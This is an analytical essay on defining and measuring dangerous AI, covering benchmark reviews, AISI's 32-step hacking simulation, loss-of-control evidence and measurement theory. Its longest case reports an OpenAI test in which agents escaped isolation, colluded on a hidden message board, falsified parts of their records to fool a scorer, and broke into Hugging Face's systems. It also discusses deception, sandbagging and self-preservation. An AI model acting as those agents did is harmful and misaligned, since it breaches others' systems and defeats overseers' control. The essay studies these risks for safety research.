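A list can also help researchers decide which test to build next. The forum post *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?* starts from a table of AI hazards compiled by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The table gives each hazard a probability $p$ and a severity $s$, and multiplies them to get an expected severity. The post adds a score $c$ from 0 to 10 for how well current benchmarks and methods cover the hazard, and calculates

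$$\text{need} = (10 - c) \times p \times s$$

For loss of control, $p$ is 60% and $s$ is 50, so the expected severity is 30, the highest in the published table. Its coverage score is 7, so its need is $3 \times 30 = 90$. But "mute news", the tendency of social media to show people only views they already hold, ranks first. Its expected severity is lower, at 22.5, but its coverage score is 0, so its need is 225.

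The result depends heavily on the coverage score, which the post describes as subjective. If loss of control scored 2 for coverage instead of 7, its need would be 240 and it would come first. A low score would be easy to defend, because the post describes Anthropic's work on sabotage as one of the only papers on the subject and says that more benchmarks are urgently needed.

The entry for loss of control also has two meanings. In the table, it means that people gradually lose their say in decisions, while in the discussion below, it means that AI systems operate outside the limits their creators set. The severity score is for the first meaning, but Anthropic's tests of whether a model can get around its overseers are about the second, so multiplying the two numbers doesn't measure how badly either kind of loss needs a benchmark. A definition of loss of control would have prevented this, so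 the commenter could fairly blame the lack of a definition, but it didn't require defining all dangerous AI.

A reader of the ranking also pointed out that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, every other hazard on the list would become more likely. One of the people behind the ranking agreed and suggested raising the other probabilities accordingly. That would help, but the entries aren't really separate, so adding self-improvement as one more row would miss most of what makes it dangerous.

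### The case for lists

Lists are still useful despite these problems, and their biggest practical advantage is that people can begin before they agree on a definition. Karnofsky argued that thorough research on thresholds, tests and safeguards could take years, during which AI might advance quickly. Companies weren't waiting for a consensus before building larger systems, so in his view they shouldn't wait for one before planning safeguards. Stix and colleagues found that there was still no shared definition of loss of control, which suggests that reaching a consensus could take a long time.

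Lists also let specialists work on the dangers they understand. A biologist can write a good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons without having an opinion on whether AI systems will seize power. Some of this work has to happen separately anyway. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it leaves that category for research in consultation with the government. Other experts can check a biological test even if they can't see the nuclear one.

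An error in one entry also does limited damage. If OpenAI was wrong to remove persuasion, its tests for biological weapons are still as good as before, whereas a mistake in a governing definition can affect every test derived from it. Companies can also revise a list easily. OpenAI has split one category into three, demoted another and dropped yet another without having to redesign the rest.

This last advantage is limited because every entry had to meet the same criteria. If the requirement that a danger be measurable excludes one that nobody can test yet, it will exclude others for the same reason. The commenter is worried about errors of this kind, which recur throughout the list and don't show up in any single test.

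### What 210 benchmarks cover

The most detailed evidence against lists comes from the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues. They sorted the benchmarks with a grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. It asks whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, which gives four groups:

- **Known knowns (170 benchmarks):** risks that researchers have documented and actively monitor, such as toxic language or a fixed set of prompts for tricking a model into breaking its rules.
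- **Known unknowns (33):** risks that researchers expect but don't fully understand. Some of these benchmarks use a program to keep altering prompts until it finds new ways to trick the model.
- **Unknown knowns (5):** problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but that safety testers tend to overlook. For example, models often do worse in situations unlike their training data.
- **Unknown unknowns (2):** behaviour that nobody had foreseen. One of the two used language models to write new tests, and the other let AI agents interact with one another.

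Part of this imbalance follows from what a benchmark is. Fixed tasks can hardly test for something nobody has thought of, and 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data. The review's benchmarks came from a search for papers with the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. That search would have missed exploratory work described in other terms. Finding few benchmarks for unknown unknowns is therefore a weaker result than finding little safety testing of any kind for them.

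Placing benchmarks in the grid also involves judgement. A team that builds a benchmark for unfamiliar situations already knows about the problem, so "unknown" has to mean unknown to most safety testers. Two of the reviewers first labelled ten benchmarks independently and discussed where they differed. The whole team then divided up the rest, and a second person checked each label.

Yu and colleagues collected benchmarks until new ones no longer revealed new patterns. This seemed to happen after 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure. That is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, so 170 out of 210 may not be the true proportion for the field. They describe their counts as indicative trends. Their definition of safety is broad enough to include fairness and privacy, so the figures are weak evidence about the private tests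 that companies run for weapons or hacking.

They also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail, so a rude remark and a recipe for nerve gas can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 come with a principled reason for the levels used.

A failure rate also doesn't show how often people will meet the failure. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

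$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}$$

Take Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On one benchmark it refused 84.8% of requests about violence and extremism and 80.6% of requests for sexual content, which look like similar results. But in a large collection of real conversations, 0.79% of queries concerned violence or extremism and 5.93% concerned sexual content. The estimated exposure is therefore about 12 per 10,000 queries for violence and 115 per 10,000 for sexual content, nearly ten times as many. (The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results of these two categories, but its appendix has them the right way round.)

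The correction is rough, since people in real conversations may make milder requests than those in the benchmark. It also leaves out severity, so it can't show which of the two categories does more harm.

The review also includes a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is useful to a health official deciding where to intervene, but it could mislead someone asking which model is more dangerous, because having more users doesn't make a model's responses worse.

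In their review, Yu and colleagues write that only 72 benchmarks, or 34%, "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". This figure makes more sense as the share of benchmarks that document their limitations than as the share that say what they test, because the examples they give are statements of limitations, such as a warning that a model may have seen the test questions in training. On that reading the criticism is still fair, because without such a statement a reader may take a good score on one danger as reassurance about others.

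### Would a definition have found the gaps?

Some of these gaps have little to do with definitions. Nobody can learn from a definition of dangerous AI how many teenagers use a chatbot or how often people ask for violent material. A definition with degrees, like Apollo Research's scale of loss of control, could provide a reason to rank some failures above others. But tests for toxic language, bias and privacy would each need a different scale, since few of the harms they cover involve loss of control.

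Working backwards from an unwanted outcome could help more with the unknown knowns. An analyst who asks what might cause an AI system to ignore a shutdown command would probably consider that the system might never have encountered such a command in training. That would lead the analyst to existing research on unfamiliar situations, which someone listing alarming abilities could easily miss. This is probably the strongest argument for starting from a definition, although the analyst would need to state only one unwanted outcome, which would not have to cover bioweapons and biased hiring as well.

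A definition, like a list, can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. An analyst may use it to find new ways to reach the outcome it describes, but won't find a different outcome. Yu and colleagues recommend open-ended search instead. Programs can keep changing prompts to see which ones make a model fail, groups of AI agents can interact under observation, and outsiders can report failures that the testers never considered. Yu and colleagues also want the people whom a system affects to help choose what to test.

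They are among the sharpest critics of current benchmarks, and they don't want a governing definition. They write that safety "is not a unitary concept" and that nobody can fully specify its requirements in advance. They want the developers of each benchmark to define the particular harm it targets and state whose values it relies on. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Their proposal is close to what Duan wanted in 2022, and it would help with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to.

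Open-ended search still needs some definition of harm, because a program that alters thousands of prompts must be told how to recognise a harmful response. In the trial on teenagers' mental health, an AI judge agreed exactly with a human expert on 77% of 30 sampled responses. Most disagreements arose because the expert picked up on a meaning beyond the explicit wording. An automated search could miss the same kind of harm. Human testers have an advantage because they can notice that something is strange and decide later whether it is dangerous.

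OpenAI has begun to bring in more outsiders to do this. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four independent evaluators, who will get access to unreleased models, source code and training data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One of the four, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The company was under political pressure to take this kind of step after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

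The danger behind that break-in was already on OpenAI's list. More than a year earlier, the *Preparedness Framework* had warned that strong hacking skills would be more dangerous in a model that could also work alone for long periods. Such a model might bypass the barriers around it, and OpenAI might then lose its ability to track every other risk. The company's rules called for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but this kind of danger can arise earlier, during the tests themselves.

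## Do results on separate parts show whether the whole is dangerous?

Testers end up with scores on separate abilities whether they start from a definition or a list. Judging what the whole system could do takes more information than those scores contain.

### Multiplying the parts

Suppose that a system needs four abilities to survive on its own, as in METR's definition of ARA, and succeeds at each in 80% of attempts. If the results are independent, so that success at one ability makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, its chance of getting all four right in the same attempt is

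$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

If the four abilities don't fail independently, the system's success rate can be anything from 20% to 80%. Each ability fails in 20% of attempts. If all four always fail together, the system fails in only those 20% of attempts and succeeds in the other 80%. If no two ever fail in the same attempt, their failures add up to 80% of attempts, and the system succeeds in only 20%.

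Four accurate tests can therefore fail to show whether the system usually succeeds or usually fails at the whole task. To narrow the range of possible success rates, a tester has to know how the failures overlap, and the obvious way to find out is to watch the system attempt all four parts together.

The 80% could also be a tester's confidence that the system has an ability at all. The same limits apply, but independence is even less likely. If the tester discovered that the system had been deliberately underperforming, they would have to raise all four estimates.

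In a long chain of steps, small differences matter a great deal. If a system gets one try at each of $n$ steps, and succeeds at each with an independent probability $p$, it completes the chain with probability $p^n$. For 32 steps this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the chance of completing the chain, though the rise would look trivial on a leaderboard. The change is easier to see in the failure rate, which falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. A tester would need several hundred attempts by each system at a typical step to tell the two apart with any confidence, and few safety tests are that large. A threshold based on the score for one step could easily miss the difference.

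### A 32-step attack

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models on both the separate skills used in hacking and a whole attack. It tests the skills with puzzles that each require a particular one. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. To test a whole attack, AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation that runs from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

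Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By May 2026, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that this version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a related OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, achieved a full takeover in its best attempt.

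The rise from three successes to six matches the doubling in the table, but ten attempts is a very small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing, a gap of three or more would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before, so this is better evidence of progress.

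The puzzle scores would have predicted these results very badly. If every step were as hard as an expert puzzle and the model had one independent try at each, a 73% success rate would let it finish about one attempt in 24,000, but Mythos Preview finished three in ten.

Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert puzzle, but retries also help a lot. If the model had three independent tries at each step, its chance of passing a step would rise from 73% to 98%, and its chance of finishing would be about 53%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of this exercise with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which leaves plenty of room for retries. The Decoder reports that performance was still improving at that limit, so even the completion rates are lower bounds on what the models can do.

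Retries aren't fully independent either. A model that misunderstands a step may fail in the same way every time, and on a well-guarded network, one failed try might alert the defenders and make every later step harder.

The results for Opus 4.6 point to another problem with the simple calculation. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none. This could be bad luck over a small number of runs, or one or two steps could be much harder than the rest and stop nearly every run. In that case, a model could improve at the easier steps and still finish almost no runs, then start finishing often once it learned the hard ones.

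Ordinary software testing relies on component tests and a limited number of tests of how the components interact. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for AI agents, which often fail because of how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents work together. They still consider component tests necessary. They reviewed 262 papers on checking such systems, but their argument about components comes from their own analysis, not from a count of the papers. AISI's results fit that argument well, since the 73% and the three successes in ten come from the same model and neither could have been worked out from the other.

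Even completing all 32 steps of the simulation does not show that a model is dangerous, because those steps are only part of what a catastrophe would require. Someone would also have to use the model for a serious attack, or the model would have to start one itself, and the target's defences would have to fail. Sceptics mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

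### Eight properties of loss of control

Uuk and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they assessed the evidence for loss of control. They took eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for a power-seeking AI to escape control, and chose 19 studies that tested for at least one of them. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, content validity (whether it covered the whole property) and external validity (whether its results would carry over to real use). The team then classified each property using these ratings and whether the evidence was for or against it. They called a property "highly plausible" if there was good evidence for it and "weakly plausible" if that evidence was limited. Properties with evidence against them were highly or weakly "implausible" on the same basis, and those with very poor or contradictory evidence were "speculative".

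They also estimated how stricter or more generous raters might have judged:

| Property | Verdict | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting on its own) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
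| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

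Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. The evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

These verdicts aren't probabilities, so nobody could multiply them even if the properties were independent. Uuk and colleagues don't try to combine the verdicts. They explain that the properties may all be necessary but not sufficient together, and that no validated model describes how the properties combine.

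The admission is honest, but it makes the overall verdict hard to interpret. That verdict, "weakly plausible", is also the highest rating that any of the eight properties received. If a system needs all eight, the property with the least support should matter most. That property is situational awareness, which they rated weakly implausible. They could reply that their verdict only summarises the evidence and that newer models may be more aware. Still, an official who reads that loss of control is weakly plausible will probably take it as a judgement about the whole.

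They doubt that the properties are independent. An AI system may need to know that it is being tested before it can reliably hide its abilities, so evidence about awareness is also evidence about deception. They add that existing tests don't systematically account for ordinary skills that a dangerous system might rely on, such as searching the web.

The two studies of autonomous replication show how much the results can depend on whether testers examine parts or something closer to the whole. Black and colleagues tested many of the separate tasks that replication requires, and their results suggested that models fell short. Pan and colleagues used fewer but more integrated scenarios and reported that models could replicate themselves. Neither study covered the entire process, which includes getting money and avoiding detection, and they may have disagreed for other reasons. More studies of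 separate tasks would probably not resolve the disagreement.

No study earned the top rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because an experiment realistic enough to earn that rating would be irresponsible. Evidence from real settings may therefore come mainly from accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave each agent a task and turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents apart and offline, but many found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

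OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that it made mistakes, some of which they may have missed.

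Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would check how they got the answers, and they went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for clues about it. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

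The attack did harm, though far less than people usually have in mind when they talk about dangerous AI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Shevlane and colleagues and OpenAI's framework both set far higher thresholds for harm. The incident would probably be a deviation on Apollo Research's scale.

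It is harder to say whether the agents eluded human control. They got round OpenAI's barriers, and some falsified small parts of their own records, apparently to fool the scoring program rather than people. When OpenAI rebuilt the storage system that agents had used for an earlier message board, other agents soon found a new way to communicate. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. However, Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. Regaining control took a lot of work but was clearly possible, so this was not a loss of control by the International Report's definition, though it arguably was by the wording of the EU's code.

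The agents differed most from the commenter's system in how they sustained themselves. OpenAI supplied their computing power, and their numbers grew because OpenAI launched more of them. When a large share of them stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, the attack began to fade. This would not happen to a system that could pay for its own computers.

Even so, the group's work continued after individual agents stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. Over four days, the agents also developed better tools and ways of working together. The commenter's first property also allows for a system that can improve itself, and a loose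 reading of that could include the group.

On a stricter reading, the group was harmful and temporarily out of control but not self-sustaining, so it did not meet the commenter's definition of dangerous AI. Under the fault tree example, these agents would have been judged not dangerous if tests showed they couldn't copy themselves, but they didn't need to copy themselves to carry out the attack.

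### A model or a group?

OpenAI meant to test individual agents but unknowingly tested a group. Its scores were supposed to come from separate attempts, but the agents shared answers, so their attempts weren't independent.

A group can do much more than its members because only one of them has to solve each problem. Suppose that a single agent has a 1% chance of getting past some obstacle. If 700 agents try independently, and any that succeeds tells the others, the chance that the group gets past is

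$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999$$

With four such obstacles in a row, a single agent would succeed about once in 100 million attempts, and the group would succeed more than 99% of the time. These figures exaggerate the group's advantage, since copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, and 700 agents are no better than one at something none of them can do. But a tester who knows only that a single agent gets past one obstacle 1% of the time can't tell how large the advantage is.

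Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. Part of the reason was that some agents tried experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. This is the researchers' judgement, made without a comparison group. A better test would give the same total computing power to one agent, to many separate agents and to many agents that can communicate. Testers could then distinguish the effect of cooperation from the effect of having more attempts.

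The group also affected what its members were inclined to do. During the main part of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents refused and left. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A tester who examined the first agent on its own might have seen it hesitate and concluded that it was safe.

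The agents' instructions and surrounding software also mattered. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when it had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained partly for persistence and for working with other agents. A test result for "the model" alone would therefore have been misleading even if the agents had had no message board.

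So the tests should have covered, as one system, everything that could affect what the agents did together: the model, its instructions, the number of copies, their budgets and any storage they shared. This is close to what Clymer and colleagues want developers to define at the start of a safety case. But nobody can test every arrangement, and testing large groups carries its own risks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't band together and escape their test environments.

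### A better definition or a longer list?

People who want to start from a definition can point out that no single entry on a list describes the incident. OpenAI's list included hacking, and in 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had suggested testing whether models would collude with other AI systems. But the trouble came from skilled, persistent agents combined with impossible tasks, a place to leave messages and too little monitoring. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. That warning is close to the commenter's complaint about itemising AI, and the incident is good evidence for the complaint.

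The incident is weaker evidence for the commenter's proposed definition, which would have excluded these agents. A definition that covered them would have to be something like "AI systems that act on other people's computers without permission". That would be a good top event for a fault tree, but it wouldn't cover the terrorist's chemical-weapons model. The incident supports testing whole systems, which doesn't require a single definition of dangerous AI.

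OpenAI responded mostly by adding to its list. Besides the new test, it is training models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. It also now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but a new entry for collusion would achieve little if testers only asked one model about a hypothetical situation. They would need many agents, long runs and something for the agents to share, so the entry would work only if testers already had the whole system in mind.

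OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring for its investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

People had also noticed the problem earlier. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using a message board during the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had the evidence but did not recognise how serious it was. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a test.

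A definition would have been most useful here, because the staff needed an agreed statement of what should make them stop the test, such as agents communicating when they are supposed to be isolated. That statement would have had to set a much lower threshold than a definition of runaway AI, because stopping the test would probably no longer help once a system could sustain itself and resist every attempt at control. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one.

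## Can something be measured before it is defined?

The commenter's argument depends on the premise that nobody can say which AI is not bad until they know what bad AI is. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates seems to say the same about courage, piety and beauty, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

### Socrates and Geach

In the *Euthyphro*, a man is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, a good answer has to fit every kind of piety, fit nothing else, and explain what makes pious things pious. "What all the gods love" fails because it doesn't give that explanation. "AI that no sensible expert would release" would fail in the same way. It might be true of every dangerous system, but a tester wouldn't know from it what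 to look for.

Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, finds two principles in Plato's dialogues. The first is that someone who doesn't know what a virtue is can't know whether anything is an example of it. The second is that they can't know anything important about it either, such as whether people can teach it. The commenter applied the first principle to bad AI.

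The philosopher Peter Geach attacked this way of thinking in 1966 and named it the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf quotes his main objection: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". Geach thought that a set of examples could be more useful than a formal definition. People can start from agreed examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or use an agreed criterion to judge examples.

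Taken literally, the commenter's premise is false. People knew that a pocket calculator isn't dangerous AI before anyone tried to define dangerous AI. But the commenter has a stronger case when people agree on neither the examples nor the criterion. Geach thought discussion was futile in that situation, because people can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. Experts who argue about whether a gradual handover to AI counts as loss of control are close to this situation, though they agree on some clearer cases.

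Some scholars defend Socrates by limiting his demand for a definition to controversial cases, like Euthyphro's prosecution of his father. Green's *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy* treats the demand as a rule for conducting an inquiry instead of a claim about what people can know. This version suits AI testing because people argue about the newest models, while simple devices like pocket calculators don't need a test.

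Wolfsdorf thinks this reading of Plato is too weak, because Socrates also questions judgements that everyone around him accepts. Most Greeks would have called harming an enemy a clear example of justice, but Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. Widely accepted judgements about AI could also come into question. Many people might consider an assistant that quietly does all of an office's work safe, until they ask whether the office could still manage without it.

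The best defence of Socrates is probably Prior's (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*. Prior argues that for Plato, knowing something includes being able to explain it. Someone who can't say what courage is may still have true beliefs about who is brave. They can use those examples to look for a definition, but they can't know that the examples are genuine until they have one. In the *Laches*, Socrates accepts that a soldier who stays in line and faces the enemy is brave, then asks what he has in common with people who are brave in other ways.

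That is a sensible standard for a safety decision. A company that releases a model should be able to explain why it is safe, not just turn out to be right. On Prior's account, though, people can start from examples and reach the definition later, so even this defence doesn't support the commenter's order of work. Futter (2019) goes further in *The Socratic fallacy undone*, arguing that when someone fails to define a virtue, Socrates concludes only that they haven't yet put their knowledge into words. If so, the lack of an agreed definition of dangerous AI doesn't show that testers can't recognise it.

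### Thermometers came before a theory of temperature

The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in his book *Inventing Temperature*, shows how people can measure something they can't yet define. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, scientists first had to decide what could serve as a fixed point and how to compare different instruments. A fixed point is something that always happens at the same temperature, such as water boiling under the right conditions. But it is hard to check that the temperature is constant before anyone has a thermometer, as The Roots of Progress' *Inventing Temperature* points out.

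In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* quote him saying he could not learn what the degrees on any of their thermometers meant.

People first judged temperature by touch. They then made thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numbered scale. In rough outline, people trusted the liquid in a glass tube because it usually rose when something felt hotter. But suppose someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, while the liquid in the tube settles at a single level. The person concludes that their hands were misleading, even though they trusted the tube only because it had mostly agreed with touch.

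With a trustworthy tube, thermometer makers can look for things that always bring the liquid to the same level, and use two of these as fixed points to mark out a scale. They can then use the thermometer to check the fixed points. Water, for instance, can sometimes get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling, so makers have to say more exactly which kind of boiling counts.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". An episode of The HPS Podcast with him describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

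Agreeing on fixed points didn't settle everything. NYU's notes on a later chapter give Chang's figures for thermometers filled with three different liquids, all of which read 0 and 100 at the same two fixed points:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When a mercury thermometer reads 50, a water thermometer reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, someone would need to know the true temperature, which would require a thermometer they already trusted. Without one, people could say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, choose one liquid by convention, choose whichever makes the laws of physics simplest, or insist that only one can be right.

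AI tests could disagree in the same way. Two tests might both rate GPT-2 as harmless and a system that had seized a country's power stations as extremely dangerous, but rank the systems in between differently. A definition that described only the extremes wouldn't show which test was better.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the thermometer to show how a measurement can become better than the standard people first judged it by, which in this case was touch. Observers agreed on the reading of a mercury column, and the readings revealed regularities that touch could not, such as that samples of the same material melt at almost the same temperature. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by events too small to see, came later. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer.

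This history is good evidence that an exact definition doesn't have to come first. But it doesn't show that people can measure without any concept of what they are measuring. The makers of the early instruments knew they were trying to measure whatever makes things feel hot, and a tube whose level was unrelated to that would have been useless to them.

### How psychologists test a test

Cronbach and Meehl had a harder problem than the thermometer makers. A psychologist can check a hiring test by seeing whether people with high scores go on to do the job well, but there may be no accepted standard for checking a test of a quality like anxiety. They argued that the psychologist should then use many kinds of evidence to judge which underlying quality best explains the scores, a question known as construct validity.

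In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the student's career aims or social class. Ambition would not produce that pattern, so anxiety is the better explanation.

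Cronbach and Meehl held that a term like "anxiety" gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They thought psychologists could say exactly what anxiety is only when they knew all of those laws. This almost reverses the Socratic order, because the exact definition comes at the end of the research.

They also give an example of results changing a concept. A psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven parts, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Scores on four of the parts correlate and scores on the other three don't, so the psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. But then people who do well on those four parts also do well at arranging blocks, with instructions given in mime, so the psychologist has to revise the concept again.

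An AI researcher could try this with tests of self-replication, evasion and harm. If models that scored high on one test also scored high on the others, "dangerousness" might be a single trait that one number could describe. If the scores weren't correlated, that would be evidence against a single trait but not against the commenter's sketch, which requires a dangerous system to have all three properties but doesn't predict that they usually occur together. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warn that agreement between the parts of a test supports the test only if the theory behind it predicts that agreement.

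Cronbach and Meehl concluded, however, that people can't validate a test publicly unless its users accept substantially the same account of what it measures. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people and another includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The commenter could fairly quote their conclusion in support of definitions, but it applies to the users of one test at a time.

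### "Uncontrollable" at four levels

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate arguments about concepts from arguments about measurements. They distinguish four levels:

- **Background concept:** everything that people might mean by a word.
- **Systematized concept:** the particular meaning that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition.
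- **Indicators:** the procedures for scoring cases.
- **Scores:** the results of applying those procedures.

Adcock and Collier's main example is democracy. Someone might complain that Mexico did not deserve 5 out of 10 for democracy before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. If the scoring procedure doesn't match the researcher's definition, the measurement is at fault. But the critic may instead want a different definition. Adcock and Collier think definitions are worth arguing about, but that this argument isn't about whether the measurement is valid. Researchers can therefore measure democracy well under a stated definition while others still disagree about what the word should mean.

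Results can also lead researchers to improve the definition. Some definitions of democracy required only procedures such as free elections. Several Central and South American countries met these definitions even though the army kept control of parts of the government. Calling these countries democracies seemed wrong, so some scholars added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule.

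Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of the four levels to generative AI. They complain that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the test. Two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from broad definitions, so the paid workers who help build them have to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to write down the systematized concept separately, partly so that people who can't read code can object to it. If researchers wanted to measure demeaning language, disabled people might tell them to include calling someone "inspirational" for being disabled.

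The background concept of "uncontrollable", for example, includes systems that resist shutdown, escape onto other computers, behave in ways nobody can predict, or are indispensable to an organisation, and no single test could cover all of these.

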